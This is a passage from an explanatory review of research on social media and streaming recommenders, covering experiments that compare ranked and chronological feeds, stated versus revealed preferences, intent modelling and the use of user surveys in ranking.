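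In their essay, Vendrov and Nixon also estimated the harm without measuring it. They calculated that people spend about 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years every year. They assumed that better recommenders would improve this time by 1%, and concluded that the existing ones cause a loss equivalent to a million years of healthy life annually. Usage figures supported the hours, but the 1% was a guess, and they accepted that the true loss could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. They had also blamed recommenders for addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalisation. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", though they said their main argument did not strongly depend on it.

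Another reader, who had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations, suggested a minimal test, that people should be better off with the recommender than without it. A system could pass that test and still be much worse than one that followed its users' wishes. Researchers outside the companies have since compared real feeds with several such standards.

### Asking people about each tweet

Smitha Milli led one of the most direct comparisons, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The study recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random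 order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table gives each difference as a number of standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings usually vary. The last column uses that number to estimate how often a random tweet from the ranked timeline would score higher than a random tweet from the chronological timeline, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve.

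| Rating | Difference (ranked minus chronological) | Ranked tweet scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 63% |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | 0.75 | 70% |
| Reader's own anger | 0.27 | 58% |
| Reader's own happiness | 0.12 | 53% |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 | 45% |
| Reader wants more tweets like it | 0.06 | 52% |
| Reader wants more like it, political tweets only | −0.18 | 45% |

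People wanted the tweets in the ranked timeline very slightly more overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time with the ranked timeline, so the greater use came with almost no increase in how much people wanted the tweets.

The ranked timeline made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings for retention.

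The researchers then built a third timeline from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, −1 if they did not and 0 if they were indifferent, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and readers felt happier with it.

Ranking by stated preference also had a drawback, which was that the tweets it removed came mostly from the other political side. Hostility fell mostly because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new timeline did not significantly change how people felt about either side, compared with Twitter's.

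An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the reverse for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference, in which case asking people to reflect will not remove it.

The study also tested a modified version that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so the rule can improve a timeline without placing a tweet someone rejected above one they wanted.

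These results reflect choices among only 20 tweets at one moment. Engagement ranking had selected about half of those tweets, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side for anyone to prefer. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They judged tweets one by one, which is more deliberate than scrolling. Their answers did not affect their real feeds, and people might answer differently if Twitter used the answers to rank tweets.

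### What people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, went further by making recommendations based on people's stated preferences and recording their reactions. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then used these answers to train models to predict both kinds of preference for ten of the articles, using only a person's responses to the other 42.

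In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 articles and received one recommendation from the remaining ten. The researchers randomly assigned each person a recommendation based on their predicted actual preferences, their predicted ideal preferences or chance. Both personalised methods beat the random one, the Netflix engineer's easiest test, on every measure. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal models chose different articles. All ratings below are on a seven-point scale.

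| Response | Based on actual preferences | Based on ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. A company would choose the scandal if it compared clicks, but the finance tips if it asked readers whether they felt better off. Participants also said they would pay more for a service that used the ideal model.

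This is some reassurance for a company worried that following people's stated wishes would drive users away. But the difference in willingness to return was only 0.18 points, while enjoyment was 0.5 points lower. Nobody used the service for as long as a month, and people might miss the articles about scandals after several weeks of worthier ones. Everyone also had to read the recommended article, even if they had not chosen it, although the researchers found that whether people had chosen it did not alter the main effects.

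The questions also overlap, because a system trained to find what people say they would ideally read will probably find articles that people say improve them. Participants may have given answers they thought reflected well on them, although they admitted enjoying these articles less.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults divided a fixed budget of coins among types of post. This is a stricter measure than asking what they would ideally read, because giving more coins to one type leaves fewer for the rest. The researchers compared these choices with what the same people engaged with in a mock feed of eight posts, and recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving it one coin or none. This definition misses people who give most of their coins to investigative reporting and then ignore it.

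### How much time people would rather not spend

People may want every item in their feed and still wish they had stopped sooner. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure this in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

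At the start, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. To find out whether people act on such wishes, the researchers let a random group set daily time limits for each app. A limit took effect the next day, so people could set it before they felt tempted. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group used it, and the group's average phone use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

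The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Over the three weeks of payments, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit and that cutting down makes it easier to keep use low.

The researchers combined these results in an economic model to estimate how much less people would use the apps if they had no trouble sticking to their own plans. In a 2026 paper also called *Digital addiction*, they put the reduction at 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is the best available estimate of the excess use that two-system models describe. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

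The 31% figure depends on the model, and the time limits alone reduced use by only about half that much. People can set limits only against temptations they expect, and Allcott and colleagues found that participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, so an ordinary settings menu would probably have had less effect.

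The sample was not representative, but the estimate rose when the researchers weighted it to match the national population. The experiment ran early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common, so the figure may not describe current habits. The total also includes web browsing, and the experiment did not vary the recommender. Some of the 48 minutes could come from messages, searches or boredom, and might remain under a different ranking.

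Allcott and colleagues estimate that this unwanted use costs Americans about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single social media platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. By these figures, people are better off with social media than without it, even though they use it more than they would like, so it passes the minimal test. Paying people to cut down had only small effects on their well-being. It improved an overall measure by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better, and had no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

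### When a like is an instruction

Time limits change people's behaviour from outside the feed, but some people also change how they behave inside it to train the algorithm. Shirali's model showed how much foresight this can require, but not whether people have it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024) tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the results for 657.

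Each person listened to songs for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The songs were random throughout, so any difference between the groups came from what people believed.

Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered more used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered more. The researchers had also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. This half liked or disliked 3.6 more songs and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening to train the system faster.

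Participants might have been trying to please the researchers by using the buttons mentioned in their instructions. Cen and colleagues think this cannot fully explain the results, because people expecting recommendations also clicked more on controls that the instructions had not mentioned. Nearly half the participants said they try to influence recommenders in ordinary life. Some keep separate accounts for different moods, and some ignore things they like because they don't want too much of the same.

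Behaviour, which is usually read as evidence of what people enjoy, can be misleading. Suppose someone enjoys a Christmas song but skips it after ten seconds because she doesn't want carols in January. The service records a dislike. Someone else may press "like" on a friend's terrible song out of loyalty. Even if the service correctly predicts both actions, it will be wrong about how much each person enjoyed the music.

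When a listener skips a carol she enjoys as a deliberate message to the algorithm, the skip may reveal what she wants to hear in January better than her enjoyment does. But a log contains no marker to separate messages from reactions. The meaning of an action can also change when people learn something new about the algorithm. If users of X read that copying a link counts heavily, some may start copying links to posts they want to promote, and a model trained on last year's data will misinterpret those copies.

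Cen and colleagues tested people for only ten minutes and told them which actions mattered. People scrolling late at night may put much less thought into training their feeds. But the effects appeared in both younger and older participants, so the habit doesn't seem limited to the young.

### Turning the ranking off

Another way to evaluate a feed's ranking is to remove it. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to run this experiment on consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. For three months, a randomly selected group saw the newest posts first.

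Users given chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms, as in the Meta results Cunningham reported. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the change had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

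*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a companion experiment with a similar result. For 23,377 Facebook users, researchers reduced the content shown from sources that shared the user's politics by about a third. The users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but eight measures of their political attitudes did not detectably change.

Neither result shows that people were getting the feed they wanted. Dull or irritating posts can waste people's time without changing their politics. The fall in time spent is also ambiguous, since it could mean, in Allcott and colleagues' terms, that people lost something useful or that they escaped some unwanted use. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that people spent less time on chronological feeds because they liked the content less.

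On Twitter, too, ranking had mixed effects on what people saw. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) tracked users for three weeks and, from the second week, restricted them to either the ranked or the chronological timeline. The ranked timeline contained less news, but what it showed was less extreme and slightly more reliable. The restriction had significant effects on what users did but little effect on what they thought of the platform. Similarly, Facebook's 2018 ranking change had hardly affected the results of its satisfaction surveys.

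*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why turning a ranking off changes so little. The study randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Because X let people choose between the two feeds, the researchers could study both turning the ranking on and turning it off.

| | Switched from chronological to ranked | Switched from ranked to chronological |
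|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Rose by 0.14 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Views on policy and current events | Moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions | No significant change |
| Hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |
| Well-being | No significant change | No significant change |

The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media. People who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts' posts even in a chronological feed. Turning the ranking off therefore didn't restore the feed they would have had without it. Most people in the Meta experiment had presumably used ranked feeds for years, so the lack of change there doesn't prove that ranking had never influenced them.

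The effect of turning the ranking on was measured in only about 1,200 people, who had chosen a chronological feed before the study and may have been easier to influence than other users. But the finding also matters for Milli and colleagues' comparison, which treated the accounts people follow as their own deliberate choice. If the ranking influenced which accounts people followed, it also partly shaped their chronological timelines, and the comparison may have understated the ranking's effect.

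### Changing the ranking from outside

Switching to a chronological feed changes everything about the ranking at once. Researchers can use browser extensions to rearrange feeds before people see them, which lets them test narrower changes without a company's help.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, ran a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people, using an extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down the feeds of one group, which then saw 91% fewer of them than a comparison group. Another group saw more of them than usual.

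In survey questions shown within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. People who saw more hostile posts became angrier and sadder by similar amounts. In a survey after the experiment, neither group reported a significant change in how often X had made them feel these emotions, but their feelings about the other party were 2.1 points warmer after seeing fewer hostile posts and 2.5 points colder after seeing more. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though they say a larger study might find small ones.

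The largest independent trial so far is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which researchers competed to design feeds that would improve relations between political groups. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five designs on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The trial ran for six months around the 2024 US election and included 9,386 people. Two designs moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved insults and outrage down. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. The other two replaced some political posts, one with posts likely to appeal to both parties and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties.

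Taken together, the designs reduced the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 points out of 100. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X, which suggests that X's own ranking did not maximize the time people spent there.

These designs served a social goal, and a feed that is better for society may not be the one its users would choose. People's reports of their experiences on the platforms became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes, while the version that demoted outrage caused no significant decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news can be upsetting and that some of the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. Milli and colleagues found the opposite trade-off with their stated-preference timeline,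 which was more pleasant but favoured the reader's own side.

The effect on polarisation is uncertain as well as small. Stray and colleagues planned to examine ten main outcomes. Even if none of the designs had any effect, ten independent outcomes would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes chance a less likely explanation. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people's phones still showed the ordinary feeds. A platform that made the change everywhere might see a larger effect, especially if people began to write different posts in response.

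### Why the results differ

The field experiments often seem to disagree about whether ranking matters, but they changed different things and asked people about them at different times.

| Platform | Change | Length | When people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, early 2023 | None; people rated tweets from two timelines | One sitting, with the option to repeat | Directly after each tweet |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Newest posts first | Three months | From two weeks to three months after the start |
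| X, summer 2023 | Ranking turned on or off | Seven weeks | At the end |
| X, summer 2024 | Hostile posts moved up or down | Ten days | In the feed and at the end |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five new rankings | Six months | Before the election and before the inauguration |

Timing explains part of the disagreement. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' trial had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day. If hostile posts make someone 5 points angrier for those 44 minutes and have no effect afterwards, the person's average anger over 16 waking hours rises by only about 0.2 points. A survey a week later would be unlikely to detect that. The person may still have good reason not to want 44 angrier minutes, so the earlier result still matters. The two surveys also measured different things, one the strength of a feeling at that moment and the other how often it had occurred, so fading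 emotions may not account for the whole difference.

The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking increased hostility, while *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* found that it made the news less extreme. Both can be true, because people can add furious comments when they share articles from reliable newspapers. Similarly, in the Facebook experiment, people without ranking saw less incivility but more content from untrustworthy sources. Someone who wants calm and someone who wants accurate news could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same feed.

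Such opposing effects may also help explain why chronological feeds did not change political attitudes. If removing uncivil posts makes people feel warmer towards the other party and adding untrustworthy political posts makes them feel colder, the two effects could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts, so there was less to offset the effect.

Effects may also differ between platforms. In one trial, the same five designs reduced use of Facebook and increased use of X. X has also changed its ranking since Milli and colleagues collected their tweets, so their results don't measure today's feed.

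A longer trial does not always produce a larger effect. In one trial, feelings about the other party shifted after ten days by about as much as the gap between parties narrowed after several months in the other. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users adjust to ranking changes over about three months, so their trial was probably long enough to measure a lasting effect on individuals.

None of these trials tested the case the Netflix engineer described. Khambatta and colleagues recommended a single article, and Milli and colleagues reordered tweets that people had already rated. To find out whether people would stay with a service that followed their stated preferences, researchers would have to rank real feeds that way for months and record what people said and whether they left.

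## Inferring intentions from behaviour and from surveys

Milli and colleagues could ask people about every tweet because each person had only about 20 to judge. A service with billions of items needs a way to learn what people want without asking about every item. It can infer their intentions from what they do, or it can question a small sample and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Either way, the company uses software to interpret people's wishes, whereas people can state them directly in a written instruction.

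### The purpose of a visit as a hidden variable

An ordinary recommender goes straight from a person's history to a prediction about the next item. An intent-aware recommender can first estimate how likely each possible intention is, then make a separate prediction for each one and average them:

P(item) = sum over all intentions z of P(z) × P(item if the intention is z)

All these probabilities also depend on the person's history.

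Suppose someone opens a video service on a Friday evening. Based on past Fridays, there is a 60% chance that they are choosing a film for the family and a 40% chance that they are watching alone. They then spend 20 seconds looking through children's films, which happens in half of family visits and a tenth of solitary ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a family visit rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.04), or 88%. The last two columns give the chance that the person will watch each suggestion.

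| Suggestion | If choosing for the family | If watching alone | At first | After the browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animated film | 20% | 1% | 12% | 18% |
| Next episode of a crime series | 2% | 50% | 21% | 8% |

The crime series is the better recommendation at first, even though a family visit is more likely, because people watching alone are so predictable. After twenty seconds of browsing, the ranking reverses.

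This example uses intentions that a person could name. Jannach and Zanker found that only a few of the systems they surveyed work from a list of named intentions. Much of the research instead uses "latent" intents, which are hidden values that the training process sets to whatever best predicts behaviour. With a named list, designers can check whether a recommendation suits the intention and explain the recommendation to the user, but they need a new list for each kind of service. Latent intents can be used for any service, but may not match any purpose a user has.

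Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" is not intent-aware by Jannach and Zanker's definition. It may suggest alternatives to a product or accessories for it, but it isn't designed to determine which the shopper is looking for.

### Spotify's study of scrolling

The best evidence for naming intentions comes from a 2019 study of Spotify's homepage by Rishabh Mehrotra and colleagues. It started from the idea that scrolling is a bad sign if someone wants to hear music immediately, but can be a good sign if they are enjoying browsing the collection (Lalmas and Mehrotra, 2021, *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations*).

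The researchers did not know in advance what intentions people had. They interviewed 12 users face to face, surveyed many more inside the app and used a clustering method to find common themes in what people wrote. This produced eight intentions:

- reaching saved music or playlists quickly
- discovering new music to hear now
- finding music for a mood or activity
- finding something specific
- finding background music
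- saving music for later
- exploring an artist or album in depth
- none in particular, because the homepage was simply the first screen to appear

They then tried to predict how satisfied people said they were, using 200,000 judgements from 116,000 users. An invented example, with equal numbers of both kinds of visit in each column, shows why intentions might help.

| Purpose of the visit | Satisfied after little scrolling | Satisfied after much scrolling |
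|---|---|---|
| Hearing music immediately | 80% | 30% |
| Browsing | 30% | 80% |
| Both together | 55% | 55% |

Scrolling is very informative in the first two rows but useless in the third. Adding the intention to a simple model as one more variable doesn't solve the problem, because the new variable can raise or lower the predicted satisfaction for all browsers but can't reverse the effect of scrolling.

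Spotify's results fit this pattern. A single model for all visits, with the intention as an extra variable, was not much better than guessing, and it was worse without that variable. Separate models for each intention did much better. A multi-level model did best overall. It allows for differences between intentions but shares information among them, so that rare intentions benefit from data on common ones. Its accuracy was over 20% higher than the single model's. It also beat seven of the eight separate models, by 4% to 14%, and roughly matched the eighth.

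The useful signals also differed with people's intentions. The time people took to find something was informative when they wanted to get to saved music quickly, but not when they wanted background music. For people exploring an artist, saving and downloading tracks mattered more.

Mehrotra and colleagues judged success by users' own reports of satisfaction, which few studies of intent do. They also learned users' intentions by asking, whereas on an ordinary visit Spotify would have to infer the intention and would sometimes be wrong, so the improvement in predicting satisfaction would probably be smaller. The study predicted satisfaction with recommendations people had already received, and did not test whether choosing recommendations to suit an intention made people more satisfied.

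### A weaker result for video

Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke (2023), in *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling*, repeated the study on Videoland, a Dutch video service with just over a million users. They analysed 2,632 survey responses. People could choose more than one intention and chose 2.18 on average, which is a problem for any model that assigns one purpose to each visit.

Knowing the intention made no difference when the researchers predicted whether someone would give a satisfaction rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. The basic model was 81% accurate with or without it, which it achieved by labelling practically everyone as satisfied. Knowing the intention helped more in identifying people who gave the lowest rating, raising accuracy from 87% to 92%. However, the model still missed about 80% of these people, and only 28% of those it identified had actually given that rating.

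Bénédict and colleagues suggest that their smaller sample and more cautious statistics may explain part of the difference from Spotify's results. The original Spotify study did not report the uncertainty of its results, and it duplicated data from dissatisfied users to balance the sample. The timing of the Videoland survey may also have mattered. The survey appeared after seven seconds on the homepage, before most people could have watched anything, so their answers were weak evidence of how the visit turned out.

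The two services also show that a company can't simply copy another's interpretation of behaviour. People exploring music tend to play it, while people exploring films read descriptions and watch trailers. Someone who watches four trailers and leaves may have found nothing, or may have chosen a film for the family to watch that evening.

### When nobody names the intention

In *Latent User Intent Modeling for Sequential Recommenders*, Chang, Karatzoglou and colleagues at Google (2022) infer intent from behaviour without needing a list of possible intents. They treat intent as a set of hidden values, which they estimate with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns a compressed, probabilistic description of its input. They then adjust the recommendations to fit. Their evidence that this works comes from offline analyses and live experiments on a large platform, rather than from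 comparing the inferred intents with people's own accounts of why they came.

Netflix uses a similar idea. *IntentRec* (Oh and Feng, 2024) uses a member's recent and older behaviour to estimate what they want from a session, such as a film, short videos or a game. It then uses this estimate to predict the next item they will engage with. According to thenote.app's *FM-Intent*, Netflix's FM-Intent adds the same kind of estimate to the company's foundation model, a general model of members' preferences. Both models estimate intent in order to predict engagement more accurately, so engagement is again the measure of success.

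Amazon's COSMO uses a language model to propose reasons why customers buy things. If someone buys a large tent and a child's sleeping bag, for example, the proposed reason might be a family camping trip. A reason written in words is easier to check than a number hidden inside a model. But a sensible reason may not be the customer's actual one, since the tent could be for a school and the sleeping bag for a nephew.

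More basically, a hidden value may represent the time of day or the type of device as easily as a purpose, because training selects for any value that helps to predict the next action. Hidden values also can't distinguish between people whose records are identical, like the sleeping adult and the sleeping baby in the rain recording example.

Jannach and Zanker cite a field test at an online shop in which a recommender changed its strategy according to the shopper's presumed intent, and purchase rates rose markedly. One could argue that the label given to the intent doesn't matter if the recommendations improve, since a shopper who finds the right product sooner has gained something. But higher sales alone don't show that the system correctly identified what people wanted.

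### Clicks that people regret

Some researchers have looked for the motive behind a single click instead of a whole visit. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864, asking about experiences such as clicking on a product without buying it or speeding through a video. Nearly everyone recognised what the researchers call hesitation, or clicking while unsure. Many also described tolerance, which is continuing with something after realising they don't want it, and associated it with wasted time, frustration and less trust in the service.

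The researchers used these answers to decide which records might indicate tolerance, such as a click followed by very brief viewing. They then changed how much those clicks counted in training. Suppose 100 people see each of two videos and ten click on each. Nine of the ten who click on the first video watch it properly, but only three of the ten who click on the second do. A system that counts every click as 1 gives both videos a score of 10. If it treats the remaining clicks as tolerance and counts each as 0.2, the first video scores 9.2 and the second 4.4.

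In live tests on a video platform with millions of users, changes of this kind raised next-day retention by up to 0.67%. Zou and colleagues used people's reports to reinterpret clicks, but judged the result by whether people came back. The researchers acknowledge that coming back is not always a sign of satisfaction. The method is still useful because the company doesn't need to ask new questions once it knows which behaviour to look for. Its main risk is misclassification, since someone who watches ten seconds of a recipe video may have needed only the oven temperature.

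### Turning a few answers into a score for every item

Surveys can also enter the ranking more directly. Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2024 that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used "item-level" surveys, which ask about a particular post or video. The method usually has four steps:

1. The service selects a small share of views at random and shows a question with each.
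2. It converts the answers into labels, such as "satisfied" and "not satisfied".
3. It trains a model to predict the label from information it has about every view, including the person's history, the subject of the video and the predicted chance of a like.
4. It runs the model on all the candidate items and adds the predicted answers to the ranking score.

YouTube uses satisfaction surveys to ask people what they thought of a video, and has trained a model "to predict potential survey responses for everyone". These predictions let it use valued watch time, its measure of time spent on videos that people rate highly, even though few viewers ever rate a video.

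Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives more detail about a recent system for short videos. Meta asks randomly selected users how well the video they just saw matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It trains a small model to predict the answers, using the main ranking model's existing predictions as inputs. Videos with a high predicted match move up modestly in the ranking, and those with a low one move down. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, to find candidate videos that suit the user's interests.

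Before this, Meta used rules to guess which videos matched people's interests. According to the surveys, 48% of the videos these rules selected were real matches, compared with 63% for the new model. The new model also found 66% of the matching videos, up from 45%. In live tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

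These results are better than the method's limitations might suggest. The model can learn, for example, that watching a video for a long time without liking it often means little interest for one kind of video and great interest for another. But it can't distinguish two people whose recorded behaviour is the same, even if they would answer a survey differently.

Predictions of individual survey answers are often weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers was typically about 0.2. If both follow bell curves, the prediction would rank two random items correctly about 56% of the time. It is more useful at the extremes. For the tenth of items with the highest predictions, the actual answers would average about 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean. Since a feed shows only a few of the thousands of possible items,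 even a weak prediction can improve it.

### Keeping the answers from getting lost

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, a paper by researchers at Meta, give an exact formula for adding survey predictions to a ranking. They asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Let p be the predicted probability of a favourable answer:

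- If p is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount, α.
- If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, the score does not change.

With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β, three videos might change places as follows.

| Video | Original score | p | Change | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (first) | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.56 (third) |
| B | 0.59 (second) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.59 (second) |
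| C | 0.57 (third) | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.62 (first) |

The company chose the cut-offs so that 80% of boosts and 60% of demotions would agree with people's answers. It doesn't adjust the scores of uncertain cases, and it only slightly lowers the score of a video just below the lower cut-off, which limits the damage from the many mistaken demotions. The original score still largely determines the ranking, so a video with very high predicted engagement can stay at the top despite a poor predicted answer.

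Another option is to train the main ranking model on the answers, but clicks and viewing times vastly outnumber them. The Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a question with about 0.5% of views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of the questions, so at most one view in 10,000 produces an answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company stops the other data from swamping these answers.

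They gave the answers their own small part of the network, which clicks and viewing times cannot alter. It learns from pairs of videos, one that received a better answer than the other:

loss = −log σ(s₁ − s₂)

Here s₁ is the predicted satisfaction score for the video with the better answer, s₂ is the score for the other video, and σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when s₁ is 2 points higher. Training reduces the loss, so it raises s₁ relative to s₂. Another training term then moves the main ranking towards the same order.

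In week-long live tests in two parts of the service, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and the measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time also rose by about half a percent in both.

Kuaishou and Meta both improved users' answers to the survey question they had trained on. This shows that the prediction works, but the question is now a target, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. A ranking model could learn to favour videos that people like to say they are satisfied with. A stronger test would be to ask users a question that was never used in training, or to ask them a week later whether their time on the service had been worthwhile.

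### Who answers

Few people respond to these surveys. Bénédict and colleagues give response rates of 4.5% at Spotify, 3% at Videoland and 2% for Google's surveys about individual items. The number of answers can still be large, since a billion views at Kuaishou's rate could produce up to 100,000. A more serious problem is that people who answer may differ from those who don't. At Videoland, people who answered the survey's first question and reached the second bookmarked three times as many titles per session as users in general. They may have been keener users, or the survey may have reminded them of the bookmark feature.

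Companies can partly correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond. Suppose a service surveys 1,000 daily users and 1,000 occasional ones.

| Group | Answers | Satisfied | Weight per answer | Weighted answers | Weighted satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 40 | 32 | 25 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Occasional users | 10 | 4 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Total | 50 | 36 (72%) | | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) |

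The simple count gives 72% satisfaction, but the weighted figure is 60%. Bakhshi and colleagues used a method of this kind to adjust for age, region, activity and time on the platform. Weighting can't correct for differences the company hasn't recorded. If annoyed people in both groups tend to close the survey, even the weighted figure will be too high.

The timing of the question can also exclude people. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it learns little about videos that people reject at once. Bakhshi and colleagues included skipped videos, which gives a fuller picture, although someone who skipped a video after one second may have little to say.

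Engagement data are not representative either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small share of users often produces most of the likes and comments, and that people can manipulate these actions to promote a post. A random survey reaches a wider group and is harder to manipulate because users can't choose which posts they are asked about. Both samples are still imperfect, since the survey sample is small and only partly corrected, while the much larger engagement sample is biased towards the most active users.

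### How the question shapes the answer

Small changes in wording can change survey results. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found significant differences between asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They had also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets such a low standard that it barely separates good posts from excellent ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones that went up to "absolutely outstanding".

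Careful testing can remove some confusion about what a survey question means. Before launching their question about returning, Bakhshi and colleagues interviewed eight Americans about what it meant to them, and seven could consistently tell it apart from similar questions. But that is a small sample for a survey in 18 countries, and people who understand a question can still answer it differently on another day.

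Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, argue that this is more than a problem of measurement, because people may not have a settled preference to measure. Which option they prefer may depend on whether the options are described as gains or losses, and their answers vary with when they are asked.

They explore the difficulty through an invented company whose executives argue about what to optimise. One wants to combine people's choices with occasional questions about whether they are doing what they most want at that moment. Another would rather ask people afterwards what they regret. A third objects that regret is a poor guide, because people might have regretted the alternative even more. He or she proposes learning from older users or letting each person choose a philosophy to follow. The first replies that people don't want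 to live like saints.

A company doesn't have to settle this disagreement to learn something from a survey. It can ask several questions at different times and see where the answers agree. If people enjoy a series of videos, call them worth their time and still feel that way the next morning, the choice of question hardly matters. If the answers conflict, the company has to decide which to follow. Lyngs and colleagues show that this decision is partly ethical, so the company can't make it with better data alone.

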